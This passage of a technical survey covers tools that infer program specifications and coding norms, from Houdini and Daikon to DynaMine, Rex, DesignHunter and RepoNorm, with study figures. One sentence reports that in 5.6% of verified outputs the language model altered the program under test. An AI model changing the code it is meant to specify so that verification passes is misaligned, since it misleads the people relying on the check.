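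Houdini, an older tool, tests candidate conditions with a verifier, whereas Daikon tests them against runs. It fills in templates much like Daikon's and removes the candidates that the verifier refutes, until all the remaining ones pass (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *SpecGen*). Lahiri and Vanegue (2010), in *ExplainHoudini*, describe the result as "a consistent subset of these candidates". Reaching it can take several rounds, because one condition may depend on another. In the discount function, result ≥ 0 follows from the code only if price ≥ 0 and percent ≤ 100. If another part of the shop's software passes a percentage of 120, the verifier refutes percent ≤ 100. In the next round it can no longer prove result ≥ 0, so Houdini removes that too.

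A proved postcondition therefore holds for all inputs that meet the preconditions, so the choice of preconditions matters. A precondition is an assumption about callers, so the verifier cannot refute it by examining the function alone. Suppose Houdini kept both price < percent and price > percent as preconditions of the discount function. No input satisfies both, so the verifier would accept any postcondition, such as "the result is 7".

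This was the usual outcome when Misu and colleagues ran Houdini on two collections of Java methods. In one of them, the verifier accepted Houdini's output for 113 of 120 methods, more than for any other tool compared. But 90.7% of the accepted outputs that contained a postcondition had preconditions that excluded every valid input.

SpecGen uses a language model instead of templates. If the verifier rejects the model's conditions, SpecGen sends back one error message at a time, with advice for common kinds of error, and the model tries again. If the model still fails after a set number of rounds, SpecGen makes small edits to the conditions and searches for a version that passes. Ma and colleagues obtained verified conditions for 279 of 385 programs in this way, compared with 98 for Houdini. (Misu and colleagues' higher figure for Houdini covers 120 of the same programs, so the two studies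 probably ran it or counted its successes differently.)

The conditions can also be much more informative than those from templates. One of Ma and colleagues' programs searches a list for two numbers that add up to a target and returns their positions. Houdini and Daikon produced only trivial conditions, such as that the list exists. SpecGen produced the conditions that the numbers at the returned positions add up to the target and that no such pair exists if the program returns nothing.

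Provers can also filter the conditions that Daikon has already tested against runs. Ernst and colleagues report that a prover confirmed more than 95% of Daikon's conditions in their experiments with Java programs. In Misu and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted Daikon's output for only 28% of the methods in one collection and 24% in the other. The first measure counts conditions, while the second counts methods, and a single condition that the verifier cannot prove is enough to fail a method's whole output. A failed proof doesn't mean that a condition is false, since the prover may be unable to decide.

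Even a complete proof shows only that the code and the condition agree. Ma and colleagues say they aim to describe what a program actually does. If the discount function mistakenly took off twice the percentage, a model could copy the mistake into its formula, and the verifier would accept it.

A proved condition may also rule out very little. Of the 14,936 language model outputs that passed the verifier in Misu and colleagues' study, 22.7% had no postcondition at all, and in 5.6% the model had altered the program. The researchers therefore took correct inputs and results, changed the results, and used the verifier to check whether the conditions rejected the changed ones. For example, discount(1000, 10) should return 900. The condition result ≤ price would also allow 901, but the full formula would not. Only 35.6% of the verified outputs had conditions that accepted at least three quarters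 of the correct results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Coding agents can use these scores to improve the conditions they write. When Misu and colleagues gave agents the scores as they worked, OpenAI's Codex met the three-quarters standard on 75% of tasks in one collection, up from 60%. The other two agents also improved, though some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

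*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a bounded model checker to larger programs, examining all possible runs up to a fixed number of steps. In one example, a function reads four bytes starting at a memory address. The language model first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. The checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable there. Since no caller in the project passes such an address, the model proposes requiring four readable bytes. The tool verifies that the known callers meet this requirement, and the checker then finds the function safe within the chosen bounds. Programs outside the project could still pass an address with fewer than four readable bytes.

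Sun and colleagues have the model read the callers as well as the function, because conditions drafted from the function alone can encode a programming error as intended behaviour. Reading the callers can help avoid copying a mistake such as the doubled discount, if their code hints at what the result should be.

### What a model's own judgement adds

Letting the language model decide which of its proposals to keep would take less work. Arvan and colleagues tried two prompts that did this, though the conditions still had to pass the tests afterwards. The first told the model to check its drafts against a list of rules and correct them. The second told it to write three drafts and keep only the conditions that appeared in at least two. The first prompt produced 16,691 surviving conditions and the second 8,654, compared with 17,643 for a plain request. Requiring agreement between drafts therefore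 lost about half of the conditions that would have passed the tests. The totals do not show whether the model threw out mainly bad conditions, since a model that proposes fewer conditions will also have fewer survivors.

Arvan and colleagues also describe work by Pei and others, who trained a model to predict Daikon's output from source code without running the program. The model's precision and recall were both 86% when measured against what Daikon reported after 200 runs, so a perfect score would have meant reproducing Daikon's wrong rules too. The model did better than Daikon only when Daikon had five runs or fewer.

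A model's approval alone shows only that a condition is plausible given the text in the prompt. But the prompt can include documentation, which may state what the program is supposed to do. Arvan and colleagues cite a study by Endres and others in which language models turned the documentation of Java methods into postconditions that would have detected 64 of 525 real bugs. A condition taken from documentation can be right even if the current code violates it. Filtering by runs or by proof tends to remove such conditions, because both filters treat the existing code as correct.

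## Inferring rules from code patterns and commit history

Mining tools can also infer rules from how programmers usually write and change code. If nearly every function that takes a lock also releases it, the project probably requires this, and one that doesn't release it probably contains a bug. Daikon would drop such a rule at the first exception. Tools that mine code patterns tolerate exceptions because they are designed on the assumption that existing code contains mistakes, and because users often want to find those exceptions.

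### Deviation as evidence of a bug

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, developed this idea to find errors in operating systems. Their tools search source code for signs of what its programmers believed. One Linux driver, for example, checks whether a memory address named card is null and, if it is, prints an error message that includes data stored at that address. The check implies that card is null at this point, but reading that data implies that it isn't, so the code is wrong whichever belief is correct. The tools need only one contradiction of this kind to report an error.

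Other patterns might be coincidences. If spin_unlock follows spin_lock once, this could be chance, but if it does so 999 times out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a bug. The tools start by treating every plausible pair of functions as a rule. They then rank the exceptions by

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the code could have followed the rule, e is the number of times it did, and p₀ is an expected rate, usually 0.9. A rule that the code follows 19 times out of 20 scores 0.7. At 190 times out of 200, the rate is the same, but the score rises to 2.4 because there are more cases. At 999 out of 1,000, the score is 10.4. A person reads the reports from the top and stops when too many of them are wrong.

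In Linux 2.4.1, the tool for paired functions found 23 errors and produced 11 false reports. About two thirds of its reports were correct, but Engler and colleagues inspected only part of the ranking. One of the errors was in a sound driver that locks the whole kernel (the core of the operating system). If a certain operation can't finish immediately, the driver returns without releasing the lock. Programmers had copied the same mistake into four other drivers. Finding it by running the code would have required the right hardware, and Engler and colleagues note that a typical site has fewer than ten of the hundreds of devices that Linux supports.

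Copied code is a problem for any method that treats frequency as evidence. Engler and colleagues describe a commercial system in which callers of a function named GetFrame checked for failure. The function later changed and could no longer fail, but the old checks remained, and programmers writing new code took them as the correct way to use it. A miner that only counted calls and checks could easily have reported the obsolete check as a rule.

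### From recorded calls to automata

A pair of functions can't describe a longer procedure. To accept connections over a network, for example, a program has to create a socket (its end of a connection), bind it to an address, listen, accept each connection, read and write data, and close whatever it opened. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, infer such procedures from runs:

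1. They record a program's calls, along with the values that it passes and receives.
2. They link calls that use the same value, such as all the calls on socket number 7, and cut out short groups of linked calls.
3. They replace the particular values with general names, so that socket 7 in one run and socket 12 in another both become x.
4. A learning algorithm merges the groups into an automaton, which is a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a call that can come next and has a weight based on how often programs made that call.
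5. They delete the arrows that programs are unlikely to follow, on the assumption that common behaviour is usually correct.

Ammons and colleagues tried this on 16 programs for X11, a system that manages windows on a screen, to find a documented rule about copying and pasting. The miner could not infer the rule from all the programs' recordings together, because there were few recordings and several of them broke the rule. It succeeded only after an expert, working with its intermediate results, removed the rule-breaking recordings. The final automaton had six states and closely matched the written rule.

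The expert rejected five programs. Two had bugs, and the other three harmlessly used the copying mechanism for a protocol of their own. Common behaviour was therefore a good guide only after someone had judged which recordings to trust, and even the correct rule did not apply to every program.

### Method calls that programmers add together

A snapshot of a project's code shows how often a pattern occurs but not how it got there. The commit history also shows which pieces of code programmers added or changed together, which omissions they later fixed, and which of two competing patterns is replacing the other.

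*DynaMine* (Livshits and Zimmermann, 2005) looks for method calls that programmers add at the same time, such as addListener and removeListener, which in many Java programs start and stop notifications from an object. It compares each new version of a file with the previous one and lists the added calls. It then searches these lists for frequent combinations, using an algorithm that retailers use to find products often bought together.

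Two numbers describe the evidence for such a combination. Suppose that a project's history contains these commits:

| Calls that the commit adds | Number of commits |
|---|---|
| lock and unlock | 27 |
| lock only | 3 |
| unlock only | 9 |

The support of a pattern is the number of commits that contain all of it, which is 27 here. The confidence of a rule is the share of commits meeting its condition that also meet its conclusion. Of the 30 commits that add lock, 27 also add unlock, so the rule "a commit that adds lock also adds unlock" has a confidence of 27/30, or 0.9. Since 36 commits add unlock, the reverse rule has a confidence of 27/36, or 0.75. Livshits and Zimmermann rank pairs by the product of the two confidences, here 0.675, so a pair scores well only if each call predicts the other well.

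This rule is much cruder than the requirement behind it. A commit that introduced the faulty Linux sound driver would have counted among the 27, because the driver calls both functions and omits the release on only one early exit. The lists of added calls don't record their order or the paths through the code. They also leave out deletions, so an agent could remove an existing unlock without breaking the rule.

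The rule can also cause false alarms. Of the three commits that add only lock, one might contain a real bug, another might repair a function that already had the unlock, and the third might leave the unlock to the calling function. A check that required both calls in the same commit would warn about all three, and two of the warnings would be wrong.

High confidence can also be meaningless if the second call is common everywhere. If 90% of all commits add a call that writes to a log, the rule "a commit that adds lock also writes to the log" will have a confidence of about 0.9 even if locks and logs are unrelated. DynaMine therefore ignores methods that programmers added more than 100 times. It also ignores the first version of each file, which adds many unrelated calls at once, so it can't find a pattern that programmers never added to an existing file.

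### How bug fixes and test runs refine the patterns

If a programmer forgets removeListener and adds it a week later, the two calls are in separate commits and don't count toward the pattern's support. Livshits and Zimmermann use such cases by treating one-line additions as probable bug fixes, citing an earlier study in which fewer than 2.5% of one-line changes added functionality. DynaMine can then rank a pattern higher if programmers have ever added one of its calls in a one-line addition.

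After a user chooses the promising patterns, DynaMine adds recording code to the program and counts how often a run follows or breaks each one. It accepts a pattern as likely if the run follows it more than five times and breaks it at most twice as often as it follows it. This standard is lenient, since it can accept a pattern that the program breaks more often than it follows.

Livshits and Zimmermann tested DynaMine on Eclipse, a programming environment, and jEdit, a text editor, which together had more than 3.6 million lines of code. They selected 56 patterns, mostly from the names of the methods or a brief look at some examples. Of these, 32 occurred during a few minutes of use, and 21 of the 32 met the standard. The runs also revealed 263 places where the code broke a pattern. All but nine of these involved pairs of methods, and the two ways of ranking pairs gave very different results:

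| | Ranking that uses bug fixes | Ranking by confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | 24 | 28 |
| Pairs confirmed by runs | 11 | 7 |
| Places that broke a pair | 222 | 32 |

Most pairs in the right-hand column had perfect confidence in both directions. Programmers rarely forget half of such a pair, so there are few violations to find. Past fixes show which pairs people do forget, and these may also be more useful to tell an agent about.

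The runs did not settle whether a pattern was a real requirement. They confirmed the pair contentInserted and contentRemoved, which jEdit calls when a user adds or deletes text. Livshits and Zimmermann point out that these calls need not match, since users can type more than they delete. The runs also confirmed freeMemory and totalMemory, which report how much memory a program has, although calling one without the other does no harm. DynaMine rejected beginTask and done, which programmers had added together 493 times, because the run broke this pattern 759 times and followed it 332 times. Livshits and Zimmermann describe the violations as likely bugs that somebody would still have to study individually.

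### Files that change together

History can also link parts of a project that have no connection in the code. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005) describes ROSE, a tool that warns programmers about places they may have forgotten to change.

Eclipse, for example, keeps a list of user preferences in a variable named fKeys. Programmers had changed this list in 11 commits, 10 of which also changed the settings file plugin.properties and the function that sets the default preferences. The rule linking them has a support of 10 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. Programmers had changed the file that contains the list 40 times, but only 20 of those commits also changed plugin.properties, which gives a confidence of only 0.5. ROSE therefore tracks individual functions and variables where it can.

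ROSE also linked a C function to a Python function, and the manual pages for several PostgreSQL commands to one another. The commands share some options, so a change to one page often applies to the rest. Ordinary program analysis would not find the connection between these pages because they contain no code.

To test the warnings, Zimmermann and colleagues took commits from eight open-source projects and left out one changed item at a time. ROSE used only the history before each commit, and only rules with a support of at least 3 and a confidence of at least 0.9. It issued a warning in 3% of cases. About three quarters of these warnings included the missing item, and about two thirds of the suggested items were correct. It also raised a false alarm on 2% of the complete commits.

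The two-thirds figure comes from a test in which something was always missing, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. If 100 of a project's next 1,000 commits were incomplete, then at the measured rates ROSE would warn about 3 of them and about 18 of the 900 complete ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The true rate of false alarms may be slightly lower, because the test counted every original commit as complete, even if its programmer had forgotten something.

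ROSE was more helpful at suggesting where to look next. Here the researchers accepted rules with a support of 1 and a confidence of 0.1. Given a single changed item, ROSE made suggestions in 66% of cases, and in 70% of those at least one of its top three suggestions was right. Its suggestions covered an average of 44% of the other changes in commits that only altered existing code, compared with 25% in commits that added or deleted something. An agent building a new feature would therefore get less help from the history than one maintaining an existing feature.

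### Rex at Microsoft

*Rex* (Mehta, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that applies the same idea at Microsoft. By then the tool had run for 14 months on 360 of the company's repositories, including code and settings for Office 365 and the cloud service Azure. It first finds sets of files that often change together. It then compares the edits within those files to learn which kinds of change belong together, and comments on a pull request if a related change seems to be missing.

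In one case, an engineer renamed a small service in the file that lists a product's services, but not in the file that matches service names to firewall rules. Those rules, which control the network traffic that may reach each service, would have stopped applying to the renamed service. In another case, an engineer changed a function's name and inputs in one script but not in the script that called it. No compiler checked the scripts, and the mismatch would have stopped the product from deploying.

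Mehta and colleagues credit Rex with improving 4,926 changes, or about 14 per repository, though many repositories had joined only recently. This is good evidence that engineers miss related changes and that a miner can catch some of them. The count does not measure how many suggestions engineers had to dismiss, and the researchers accepted more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

One example of such a false alarm involves a security scanner at Microsoft, which has a file listing known weaknesses, by line number, that it should not report again. If an engineer adds a line near the top of a script, the numbers for that script need updating, but an edit that doesn't move any lines requires no update. Rex did not learn this distinction and suggested updating the file after any change to the script.

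Rex can also miss a rule if people don't follow it often enough. Engineers at Microsoft should normally add a test when they add a feature, but those in a hurry sometimes don't. If they skip tests often, the code and its test file rarely change together, and Rex may never infer that they should.

Rex relearns its rules at regular intervals to keep up with changes in how teams work. It also adjusts its thresholds according to whether engineers edit the files it suggests. This feedback requires no extra work from engineers, but a correct suggestion that they ignore presumably counts as a failure.

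### Calls that replace other calls

The rules from DynaMine, ROSE and Rex describe things that belong together. Hora, Anquetil and colleagues (2013), in *Mining System Specific Rules from Change Patterns*, look instead for cases where programmers replace one call with another. In Apache Ant, a tool for building software, developers introduced a standard way of closing files in August 2004. They then gradually replaced the old calls, which gives the rule

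```
InputStream.close() → FileUtils.close(arg)
```

The old call still works, so a compiler accepts it. Developers were still replacing such calls in February 2010, some of them in code they had written after the new method became available. A snapshot of the code from those years would have contained both forms, with no sign that one was meant to replace the other.

Some earlier miners learned only from bug fixes, which they identified by searching commit messages for keywords or references to bug reports. Hora and colleagues use all commits, because developers also replace calls when they add features or reorganise code, and not every project labels its fixes. Their miner therefore doesn't distinguish a call that was wrong from one that was only outdated. To limit noise, it ignores changes that add or remove more than one call and requires the same replacement to occur in at least two versions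 of the code.

Hora and colleagues produced 125 rules for four projects: Ant, the web server Tomcat, the search library Lucene and the programming environment Pharo. They compared these rules with the general-purpose rules of two existing checkers, and counted a warning as correct if developers eventually made the suggested change.

| Project | Correct warnings, mined rules | Correct warnings, general rules |
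|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12% | 3% |
| Tomcat | 35% | 6% |
| Lucene | 18% | 7% |
| Pharo | 49% | 1.5% |

The mined rules did better in all four projects, but most of their warnings in each were still wrong by this measure. The measure is strict, because it counts a sensible warning as wrong if nobody acted on it. For instance, the rules for closing files in Ant gave 100 warnings, and developers fixed 37 of them. The other 63 calls may have been equally outdated but not worth fixing. For the mined rules, the paper gives a second definition of a wrong warning, a case where developers replaced the old call with something other than the predicted one, so the two columns may not be strictly comparable.

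Some of the mined rules were not new. One rule from Tomcat replaced a slow way of creating number objects with a faster one, a change developers were already making because FindBugs, a well-known checker, recommended it. The history still showed that Tomcat's developers cared about this recommendation, and they fixed 35 of the 59 places that the rule identified.

In Pharo, none of the outdated methods carried a formal deprecation label, which tells programmers to stop using a method. Some did have a comment suggesting they were outdated, such as the one on OSPlatform.osVersion(), which says the method should soon be deprecated. Where a method had no such comment, an agent that read only the current code would have had to guess whether to use it. The commits offer a better basis for choosing in those cases, even if they contain no written rule.

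### CommitAtlas and the direction of change

JetBrains' *How We Taught AI Agents to See the Bigger Picture* describes a case where an agent had to guess. The company asked the agent to move part of TeamCity, its tool for building and testing software, from an old database API to a new one. The agent's code worked and passed the tests, but it used the new calls within the old design, including the old way of handling errors. The agent had followed the surrounding code, which was full of examples of that design.

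JetBrains first gave the agent examples of similar migrations that reviewers had accepted, which improved the results. Its developers then studied the accepted commits and wrote down their common patterns, and the agent's changes began to pass review with far fewer comments. People still had to write the rules by hand, so the company built an internal tool called CommitAtlas to extract them from the commit history.

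CommitAtlas stores a project's commits in a database and has a language model describe each one from its message and edits. Before writing code, an agent can ask how to move from one API to another, or what naming convention the project uses. It receives a short guide with recommended patterns, examples from accepted commits, and links to those commits so that a person can check the evidence.

The tool gives more weight to recently accepted changes than to the most frequent pattern. If 100 places in a project use an old API and 10 use a new one, a miner that counted calls in the current code would select the old API. But if the last ten accepted commits in this area each replaced an old call with a new one, the project is moving towards the new API. A miner that gave every past commit equal weight could make the same mistake, since most of the history may date from when the old API was standard.

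JetBrains reports that agents with CommitAtlas follow local conventions more closely and have fewer pull requests rejected, but it gives no figures. The improvement is plausible, especially for migrations that are already under way. For a new kind of change, the history may contain no accepted examples to learn from.

A recently accepted patch can also mislead. Django's maintainers accepted the patch that used distinct() but later removed it, so a tool that read the history in between would have recommended the wrong function. The commits alone may not explain such a reversal. The reasons are often in review discussions, which language models can also mine.

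## Inferring design constraints and norms with language models

Review discussions have no fixed form, so a miner can't find rules in them just by counting, as ROSE does with files. A language model can restate a discussion as rules, but it may misread the discussion or add requirements no reviewer made. Recent tools therefore check the model's output against code. DesignHunter, Yu and colleagues' tool for collecting design constraints, checks each suggestion against the pull request where a reviewer made it. RepoNorm, He and colleagues' tool for collecting norms, checks each rule against the project's current files.

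### How DesignHunter reads a review

DesignHunter works on review threads, which are series of comments attached to particular lines of a pull request. Some discussions run to hundreds of comments, and language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. DesignHunter therefore divides the comments into windows of six, so a discussion of 20 comments becomes three windows of six and one of two. The model receives the previous window as background but may take suggestions only from the current one. Yu and colleagues chose six because a smaller window can separate a suggestion from its reason, while the model may overlook both in a larger one.

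The prompt has the model list the problems participants raise and drop procedural ones, such as a request to update a branch. The model then extracts each suggestion with its reasons and confirms that everything in its answer comes from the discussion.

A suggestion is only one person's opinion, and the project may have turned it down. DesignHunter checks for this in four steps:

1. It finds the lines of code that the thread is about.
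2. It compares the first version of that file in the pull request with the final version, and lists the blocks of lines that changed.
3. It keeps the blocks that overlap with the lines under discussion. If there are none, it marks the suggestion as not adopted.
4. Otherwise, it shows a language model the code before and after. The model judges whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it.

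Suppose a reviewer comments that a function should pass an error up to its caller, but the contributor only renames a variable on that line. The third step detects this change, but in the fourth step the model should identify it as unrelated to the suggestion.

If the project adopted a suggestion, the model also writes a condition describing when the suggestion applies, and DesignHunter stores the two pieces of code as an example.

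If a contributor carries out a suggestion in a different file, DesignHunter will mark it as not adopted. Its check also can't detect whether the project later reversed an adopted change, because it makes comparisons only within one pull request. Django's maintainers, for example, merged the patch with distinct() and later reversed it through a separate ticket.

### Why DesignHunter keeps rejected suggestions

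DesignHunter keeps the suggestions that fail this check, because they can show which alternatives the reviewers considered and why they chose a different one. When Django's reviewers returned to the problem of duplicate results, they compared distinct(), Exists() and dict.fromkeys(), a way of removing duplicates in Python. Only Exists() was in the final patch. If DesignHunter discarded the other two, an agent could still learn to use Exists(), but not what was wrong with distinct(), which the agent in Yu and colleagues' trial used.

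However, the label "not adopted" covers suggestions that reviewers refuted, suggestions that nobody answered and some that the check missed. Only the refuted suggestions are good evidence against a design, so the reasons in the discussion matter more than the label.

### From suggestions to constraints

Reviewers often return to the same problem in different pull requests. DesignHunter groups related suggestions using a similarity score:

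similarity = 0.8 × text similarity + 0.2 × closeness in the review process

It measures text similarity by converting the suggestions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing those lists. The problem description counts for 80% of the similarity and the proposed solution for 20%, which suits the Django discussion, where three different solutions addressed one problem. Closeness is 1.0 for suggestions from the same thread, 0.7 for the same review and 0.3 for the same pull request, with small additions if they concern the same file or came at about the same time.

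DesignHunter repeatedly merges the most similar pair of groups until no pair scores at least 0.6. Two suggestions from one thread can merge with a text similarity of 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. Two suggestions from unrelated pull requests, with no additions to their score, need a text similarity of 0.75.

A language model then goes through the merges, starting with the smallest groups. For each merge, it decides whether the suggestions concern the same problem. If they do, it combines them into one constraint with several options, each with its own conditions. Otherwise, it keeps them separate. Every option must refer to at least one original suggestion.

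One of the resulting constraints concerns Django's lock() function, which tries to reserve a file for one program. It requires the function to catch only BlockingIOError, which occurs when another program already holds the file. Catching the much broader OSError would also hide unrelated failures and change behaviour that existing programs may rely on.

Yu and colleagues extracted 10,885 constraints from six projects this way, and two experienced developers judged about nine in ten of a sample valid. To match constraints with benchmark tasks, the researchers used the review of the pull request that solved each task, or compared the constraints with the task's accepted patch. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an agent starting a new task has no such review or patch. It would have to select the relevant constraints using the task description and the existing code, which contain less information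 about the eventual solution.

### What a model adds when it writes a rule

A reference to the original comment lets someone check a rule, but the rule may still include things that weren't in the comment. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Kleene, a code review tool at the Japanese property technology company GA technologies. Kleene uses language models to turn old review threads into rules, which it then applies to new changes.

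The researchers examined 12 rules and found 56 clauses that Kleene's later comments cited as reasons. A reviewer had explicitly stated only 2 of these clauses. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no source in the threads for the other 16. A language model classified the clauses, and one of the researchers checked the classification rule by rule and agreed with it for 11 of the 12. These 12 rules were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the other rules.

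In one thread, a reviewer had asked for a minimum and a maximum number of items in a list. When the model wrote this as a rule, it added the reason that without a maximum, the work done by queries, loops and calls to other systems grows with the list. Two months later, Kleene used this reason to flag code that sent an error notification for each record in a loop, and the tool's records show that somebody changed the code. The added reason may well have been useful, but it came from the model and not from a decision by the project.

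The additions are partly deliberate. Kleene makes a draft rule more specific if the rule doesn't lead Kleene's reviewer to comment on the original change, and more general if it fails on an invented example. But Kleene never tests a draft on code where the reviewer should say nothing, so the rule can easily end up too broad. DesignHunter's conditions carry a similar risk, because a model writes them from the suggestion and the code change, and a reviewer may never have stated them.

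### How RepoNorm represents and extracts a norm

RepoNorm prepares its norms before anyone gives the agent a task, so the same set can serve many tasks. It represents each norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

where r is the rule, s is the scope (the files it covers), c is the condition under which it applies and e is an exception, if there is one. For the instruction "For new tests, use pytest", the rule is to use pytest, the scope is the folder of tests, the condition is that the contributor is adding new tests, and there is no exception. RepoNorm stores the evidence separately from the scope, because a test can be evidence for a norm about the code it tests.

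RepoNorm, by He and colleagues, looks for norms through two channels. The explicit channel uses the project's contribution guides, other documentation, configuration files and automated workflows. A simple program finds the usual files, and a language model suggests others. A model then extracts candidate norms and cites the evidence for each.

The program confirms that each quotation or setting occurs in the file. A second model call checks whether the evidence supports the rule, the scope and the condition, which should catch a norm that extends the pytest instruction to existing tests. This call also separates requirements from recommendations and descriptions. For example, the fact that one workflow runs a command doesn't oblige every contributor to run it.

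The implicit channel infers conventions from the code itself. A language model describes what individual functions do, then another call looks for a pattern in the descriptions and proposes a hypothesis. RepoNorm tests the hypothesis on a defined population, such as all the functions in a file. An ordinary program lists the functions, so the model can't choose only the examples that fit.

### The Jinja filters for empty lists

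He and colleagues illustrate the implicit channel with Jinja's filters, functions that change a value before it goes into a template. For instance, `users|first` returns the first item of a list named users, or a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. According to Jinja's *Template Designer Documentation*, how undefined values behave can depend on the application's configuration.

The filters `first` and `random` both return the undefined value for an empty list, although their code detects the empty list in different ways. From this shared behavior, RepoNorm's model infers a candidate rule: any filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns the undefined value when the sequence is empty.

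To test this, the program lists all the functions in the file that defines the filters. A text search can't settle the matter, because a function might create an undefined value for some other purpose. A language model therefore reads the code and labels each function as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. The relevant filters behave as follows:

| Filter | Result for an empty sequence | First hypothesis | Narrower hypothesis |
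|---|---|---|---|
| first, last, random | undefined value | supports | supports |
| min, max | undefined value | supports | supports |
| sum | its starting value, normally 0 | contradicts | outside the scope |
| join | empty text | contradicts | outside the scope |

The counterexamples `sum` and `join` show that the first hypothesis is too broad. RepoNorm narrows it to filters that select one item from their input and tests it again. All five remaining filters support the narrower hypothesis, so it goes on to the final checks as a candidate norm.

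Engler and colleagues' frequency-based formula gives five cases out of seven a score of −1.6, which would put this pattern near the bottom of their ranking. If a miner using it reported the pattern anyway, it would list sum and join as possible bugs, although both are correct. RepoNorm, by contrast, allows for the possibility that the rule is wrong rather than the exceptions.

Narrowing a rule in this way is risky, because a miner can make almost any rule fit by excluding whatever contradicts it. RepoNorm limits the implicit channel to one such revision, but the retest reuses the earlier observations, so the five filters in this example provide no new evidence for the narrower rule. The revision is convincing because an empty list has no first or largest item, whereas the sum of no numbers is naturally 0 and joining no pieces of text gives empty text. An agent should therefore follow the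 norm when adding a filter that selects the longest item, but not when adding one that counts items.

In a larger project, the population may contain too many functions for the model to read. RepoNorm then inspects a sample and records how many functions it left out. Any omitted function could be a counterexample, so a norm can pass the test and still be too broad.

### Why copies are not independent evidence

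The five filters provide fewer than five separate pieces of evidence. The functions for min and max both call the same helper function to handle the empty list. A programmer made that decision once, so RepoNorm doesn't count the two as independent support. It treats copied code the same way, because otherwise a copied mistake, like the one in the Linux sound driver, could look like a rule.

Programmers may copy code because they know it is how the project does things, so a copied pattern isn't necessarily wrong. But to confirm that this is why they copied it, a miner needs evidence beyond the copies, such as a comment, a written guideline or a separate implementation that makes the same choice.

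### Why Git history cannot decide alone

Candidates from both channels go through a final check, which accepts them, rejects them or marks them for review. During this check, RepoNorm can search the project's Git history, but only to answer a specific question about an existing candidate.

For the Jinja norm, one such question is whether it also applies to the asynchronous versions that some filters have, which can wait for items to arrive. In an older copy of Jinja in the Chromium browser's source code, the asynchronous version of `first` is in a separate file and returns the undefined value for an empty sequence. Jinja's developers later moved it into the same file as the ordinary version. RepoNorm can check whether they kept this behaviour, and they did, which supports applying the norm to both versions. RepoNorm counts the old and new copies of the asynchronous function only once because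 they have the same origin.

Past changes can also contradict a candidate norm, add a condition to it, or show that the project has replaced the practice. When they do, RepoNorm rechecks the current evidence. It accepts a candidate only if the current repository supports it, and rejects one only if something in the current repository contradicts it. For example, RepoNorm would reject a rule that sum must return the undefined value, because the current code returns the starting value. If a decision depends on a question about the past that RepoNorm can't answer, the candidate stays under review.

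This policy makes sense because a commit is evidence of what the project's developers wanted at the time. Checking the current files keeps an agent from following many rules they have since dropped.

The policy also has a drawback, since some of the most useful lessons of a project's history are about things that no longer appear in its code. One example is the failure of distinct() on PostgreSQL. Before Django adopted Exists(), its code might have contained nothing to support a rule against distinct(), so RepoNorm would probably not have accepted one. Unfinished migrations are also difficult. While Ant's developers were gradually switching to FileUtils.close, the remaining old calls would have counted against a rule requiring it. The history could show that those calls were leftovers, but RepoNorm might still have left a person to decide whether to accept the rule.

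Strict acceptance therefore leaves people more work. RepoNorm's accepted norms fully covered only about a fifth of the norms that He and colleagues considered relevant to their benchmark tasks, though the policy on history is only one possible reason. To find the rest, a person or another model would need to go through the candidates under review.

DesignHunter has the opposite weakness. It can learn from rejected designs, but it checks a suggestion only against the pull request where it came up, so a constraint may be years out of date. Projects can't count on somebody noticing this later. By the end of Asada and colleagues' 65-day study at GA technologies, 544 rules had gone into use, and developers had deleted only one of them.

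One could combine the two approaches by taking candidate rules from reviews, testing them against the current code and keeping the unsupported ones as warnings, not requirements. An agent told that distinct() once failed on PostgreSQL could check whether it still does. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) recommends training agents to make such checks by comparing earlier code with current code and testing historical explanations. It suggests including misleading history so that agents also learn when not to trust history.

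### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

A miner can report correct rules that the agent would have followed anyway. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, try to avoid this by having the agent attempt past changes itself. The agent gets a description of the task and the project as it was before the commit. Only after writing a patch does it see the one the project accepted. It compares the two and updates a file of lessons, where it can add a lesson, correct one or mark one as outdated. The agent receives the whole file for later tasks.

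Kleene applies a similar filter to review comments. It is designed to keep a thread only if a model that sees the code but not the comment fails to raise the same issue in up to three attempts.

Li and colleagues tested their method on an internal project for training AI models. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, learned from 24 commits and then attempted 7 later tasks, with and without its lessons. It learned either from one commit at a time or from many in parallel, and either from all kinds of commit or only from those in the same category as the task. The researchers measured how closely its patches resembled the accepted ones:

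| How the agent learned | Overlap in edited files, with / without lessons | Extra length of patch, with / without lessons | Comparisons won with lessons, Claude / Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, all categories | 80% / 61% | 69% / 159% | 55% / 58% |
| In parallel, same category | 80% / 68% | 62% / 88% | 54% / 57% |
| In parallel, all categories | 81% / 72% | 80% / 106% | 46% / 54% |
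| One at a time, same category | 71% / 71% | 122% / 113% | 26% / 46% |

The judges could also declare a tie. The lessons helped most with a concurrency bug, where one agent used them to find the right file while the agent without them edited an unrelated one.

These results are encouraging but weak. The agent without lessons was given the same 7 tasks in every row, yet its overlap ranged from 61% to 72%, so chance alone may explain differences of about ten points. The lessons also didn't help with everything the method is meant to teach. In the parallel test with commits from the same category, the judges preferred the code style of the agent without lessons in 38% of comparisons and that of the agent with lessons in 27%.

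When an agent's patch differs from the one a project accepted, the agent may have broken a convention, or both patches may be good solutions. A single comparison can't always distinguish these cases. Review comments can help, because a reviewer who asks for a change usually objects to something in the original.

### Giving a model past reviews without extracting rules

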